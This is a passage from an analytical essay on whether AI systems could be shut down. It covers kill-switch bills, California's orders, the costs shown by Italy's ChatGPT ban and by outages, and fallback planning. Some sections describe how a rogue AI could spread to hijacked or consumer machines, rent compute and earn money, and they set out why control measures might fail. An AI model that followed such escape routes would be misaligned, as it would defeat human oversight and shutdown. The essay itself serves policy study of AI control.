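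Investigators would first have to find the computers. In the researchers' optimistic scenario, the system has reached only a few data centres and is easy to trace, for example through its internet address. In the pessimistic one, many copies are running on consumer hardware or on a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all may be effectively impossible. For that case, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, destroying electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using pervasive cyber weapons. Each would severely harm people who depend on the same infrastructure.

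They would rather prevent the spread. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance websites could verify their customers' identities, which would make it harder for a system to rent computers or earn money. People could also fix software vulnerabilities before a system exploited them.

The same paper grades how ready the technology is for each measure it proposes. Data-centre controls, such as kill switches on chips, get "high", meaning that there are no technological hurdles. Measures to monitor or restrict consumer computers get "low", meaning that there are no working prototypes. These are preliminary estimates by advocates of a halt, but they have no obvious motive to exaggerate how hard it would be to control home computers. Very large models won't fit on a home computer, so the pessimistic scenario requires either a smaller model that is still dangerous or some way of dividing a large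 one among many machines.

In RAND's work on the worst case, a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, Vermeer similarly concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. Disrupting the internet could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but it would severely damage essential services and probably wouldn't be fully effective, because the internet has so many alternative routes. Releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one would be more targeted, but the idea is speculative, and people could lose control of those programs too. The person who calls a local switch trivial told Hall that doing these things on a global scale would be "almost impossible".

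### Bills and orders

American lawmakers have begun to propose giving officials the powers they lack. The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would amend the Homeland Security Act to require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut off those models.

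The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after certain incidents. These include a loss of control, or unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The government's response would have to match the severity of the incident, and companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*.

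A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If the company only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of penalties could equal its whole year's revenue from the model. A company with revenue in the tens of billions could keep defying the order for much longer.

The bill would remove one serious obstacle by giving officials a clear power to issue orders and requiring the developer to have a working means of obeying them. This strengthens the third rung of the Brown ladder. It would not help with copies running on machines outside the developer's control, including copies of open-weight models. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The criticism is a little unfair to this bill, which requires developers to maintain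 the technical ability, but it holds for the lower rungs, where officials would have to deal with data-centre operators, network companies and utilities.

The House bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. In November Feldgoise and colleagues listed it among recent proposals for kill switches, along with Senate bill 5417. Some of these proposals would let government officials order a shutdown themselves.

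California has moved faster but has not yet created a switch either. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asked experts to consider an emergency shutoff and independent audits but did not require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Five days later he appointed Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The ideas they were to consider included requiring companies to develop a shutoff for frontier models and placing independent inspectors inside the companies to check their safety work.

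Newsom released wide-ranging policy recommendations on 18 November and promoted a kill switch as a way to halt dangerous releases, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The recommendations do not oblige companies to do anything. Halting a release is easier than most tasks on the Brown ladder, because the model is still on the developer's own servers and no customers depend on it yet. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that the debate over kill switches has left it dangerously unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when this would be justified.

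## What it costs to stop AI services

Officials or companies with the power to stop an AI system may still decide that the losses from doing so would be too great. The fifth premise of the unplugging argument is that they would accept these losses, which depend on how many people rely on the system and what they use it for.

### Why dependence delays a decision

Suppose officials think a system has a probability *p* of causing harm worth *H*, and that a shutdown costing *C* would prevent it. The shutdown is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm would be $100 billion and the shutdown would cost $1 billion, the chance of harm has to be above 1 per cent. If firms, hospitals and the armed forces then build the system into their work, and the cost of a shutdown rises to $30 billion, the chance has to be above 30 per cent. Officials will then need stronger evidence, which takes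 longer to collect, so they will act later.

Some of this dependence already exists. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports more than 440 documented uses of AI in the American public sector that are "high-impact", meaning that officials rely mainly on the AI's output for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. It also reports that 60 per cent of critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI. But an organisation can adopt AI without depending on it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

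A country that stops alone also has to worry about its rivals. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each country carries on, either to avoid falling behind a rival that does the same or to get ahead of one that stops, even if both would be better off stopping together. They conclude that companies and countries can't regulate themselves and need shared rules.

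The dilemma describes a long halt to AI development well. It applies less well to an emergency, because a country that switches off one system for a day falls only slightly behind its rivals, and a system that nobody controls may harm that country first.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban about four weeks later. Neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could treat the ban as a natural experiment. They compared the change in Italian programmers' work with the change elsewhere over the same days:

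effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first analysis, appeared within weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that the Italian users' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered.

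That figure covers only software releases by users who named an organisation they belonged to. On a typical day about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the ban reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, nor did the work of users who named no organisation.

Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user is in, rose by 52 points on a scale of 100. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymity network, was about 9 per cent higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time finding these tools.

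Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper that reported the 50 per cent figure with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of over 36,000 users that compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced users produced more after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. The main loss was in routine work, where the chance that a user closed an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day fell by about a third.

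*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over four months rather than four days, using data on 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced code output by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. The longer period makes this the better estimate of how a month without ChatGPT affected programmers, and a loss of that size is noticeable but bearable.

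An emergency shutdown could cost much more than Italy's ChatGPT ban. During the ban, ChatGPT was only a few months old, and Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, as well as the chatbots Claude and Bard. Programmers in 2026 hand whole tasks to AI agents. Users also couldn't get around a shutdown with a VPN, which can bypass a national block but can't reach a server that has no power. They would have to move to another company's model or an open-weight one.

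Investors seem to have expected more damage than the programmers suffered. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban, shares in Italian firms with high exposure to the technology did about 9 per cent worse than shares in firms with low exposure. Share prices reflect guesses about the future, and in April 2023 nobody knew how long the ban would last.

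### When services fail by accident

Later evidence comes from outages, which affect everyone who uses a service. Share trading falls by roughly 10 per cent when ChatGPT is down, according to Singapore Management University. For comparison, the university cites earlier research in which a power cut affecting 0.5 per cent of American electricity customers reduced trading by 3 to 7 per cent on its first full day. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) covers only small private investors and reports a 5.6 per cent fall in volume. Many people evidently use ChatGPT when they trade, but most trading continued when it was down.

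Workers may also keep some of what they learned from AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a call-centre study in which staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. The result is encouraging for short stoppages, but outages are too brief to show whether workers could manage without the assistant for months.

People are getting plenty of practice at coping with AI outages. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. It found six such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of the increase may come from growth, because a service with many new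 users gets more complaints about the same fault. These outages mostly hit one service at a time, so customers could often switch to another.

The Amazon outage of October 2025 reached much further. It began in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, with a problem in a database service called DynamoDB. InfoQ (2025) traces the problem to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The fault was in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's entries in the internet's address directory. Other software could no longer find the database, and services that relied on it failed too, including the one that starts new virtual servers.

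AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage of 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. The database errors ended after about three hours, but a service that spreads traffic across servers had connection errors from 5:30 a.m. until the afternoon. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts the total at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected.

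Officials planning a shutdown could learn from this outage that cutting off one component can disable services whose customers have never heard of it, and that restoring the component may not restore everything else at once. The outage is weaker evidence about how much harm stopping AI would do, because it hit ordinary cloud computing of every kind and came without warning. In a deliberate shutdown, officials could exempt some services and give hospitals an hour's notice. But Amazon's engineers were trying to end the outage as fast as they could, whereas after an emergency shutdown the system would have to stay off until somebody had shown that it was safe.

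### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI failed to retire a model even though it had a replacement ready. On 7 August 2025 it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the previous flagship, from ChatGPT. Users protested at once. One wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. By 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back, and it had returned by 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

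Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Sourbut's prediction that emotional attachment would be an early obstacle to switching off AI seems right in this case.

OpenAI lost little by giving way, however. It had withdrawn GPT-4o as part of a product launch, and nobody was claiming that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. A company with evidence of serious danger would have a much stronger reason to hold firm. Holding firm would be harder if the evidence were ambiguous or secret, because users would see only that the company had taken away something they valued.

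### The money at stake

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) gives a projection of $10.3 trillion for the whole buildout from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of American GDP a year.

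Stopping AI services may cost the American economy less than figures of this size suggest, because it has gained little from the spending so far. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American output. Furman puts total spending at roughly $840 billion a year, or 2½ per cent of GDP, so a gain of 0.3 per cent is worth about $100 billion a year. Adding the effect of higher share prices doubles the gain to 0.6 per cent.

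If the construction boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession", but warns that the estimate comes from only one model.

The simulation removes investment and share gains but leaves existing AI services running. Furman's judgement that the signs of higher productivity are "debatable and not large" is more relevant to a shutdown of those services. Carollo and colleagues also find that the effect on productivity appears small so far. If AI has added little to national output, the country can probably do without it for a few days. The loss could still be larger than the gain was, because a firm that has dropped its old procedures can't bring them back overnight. Even if the average effect across the country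 is small, there could be a disaster in one hospital.

A shutdown that a country can afford may still be too expensive for the company that has to carry it out. A developer that switches off its main model loses revenue immediately and still owes rent on its data centres. Its customers may go to a competitor and stay there. These losses fall on the people best placed to stop a system early, so their willingness to do it is more doubtful than one would expect from the national figures.

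### Preparing for a shutdown, and preventing one

Organisations can reduce the cost of a shutdown in advance. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises them to plan for one, since it could disrupt work around the world. Bills in Congress give them more reason to prepare. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, on standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026. If a firm can manage for a week without its AI supplier, *C* is smaller and officials can act on weaker evidence.

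Other people want to make data centres harder to interrupt. The American Security Project wants the US government to designate AI data centres as the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector. It also wants at least $500 billion more invested in AI computing by 2030 than is currently projected. Its aim is "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres should keep working through attacks and accidents. Such an attack happened on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones struck three AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It was the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

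The most reliable designs duplicate everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware, and keep standby sites up to hundreds of miles away. A hospital would be safer relying on such a system. But a standby site that takes over when the first one fails will also take over when officials switch the first one off, unless their order covers both. Designers could build in a stop command that reaches every site, but it would need very strong protection against hackers.

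In the legal literature, Druzin and colleagues warn that if AI is part of power grids, communication networks and the financial system, people may be unable to stop it without enormous damage to society. They also argue that the right to life obliges states to act against uncertain but grave threats from AI. The same right presumably protects a patient whose ventilator depends on the grid, so a government would have to consider the deaths a shutdown might cause as well as those it might prevent.

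Lawmakers have tried to deal with the disruption that shutting down an AI system could cause. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and to take into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a system that controls a water supply, a safe state might mean that staff take over by hand.

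In November 2023, Iranian hackers broke into the industrial controllers of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the system into manual operation, according to American Security Project. Those controllers were not AI, but operators can fall back on manual operation after an AI shutdown too, if they have kept manual controls and staff who know how to use them. Both cost money every year, and a company that bought AI to save on staff will be tempted to cut them.

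Officials can also limit the harm by stopping only part of a system. They might stop an agent from acting on outside networks but let it keep answering doctors' questions, or slow a service down while its customers move to alternatives. The narrow switches that Feldgoise and colleagues describe would make this possible if officials know which part is dangerous. If they don't, they have to choose between a broad shutdown and waiting for more information. The broad shutdown is easier to choose when hospitals and utilities have a tested fallback.
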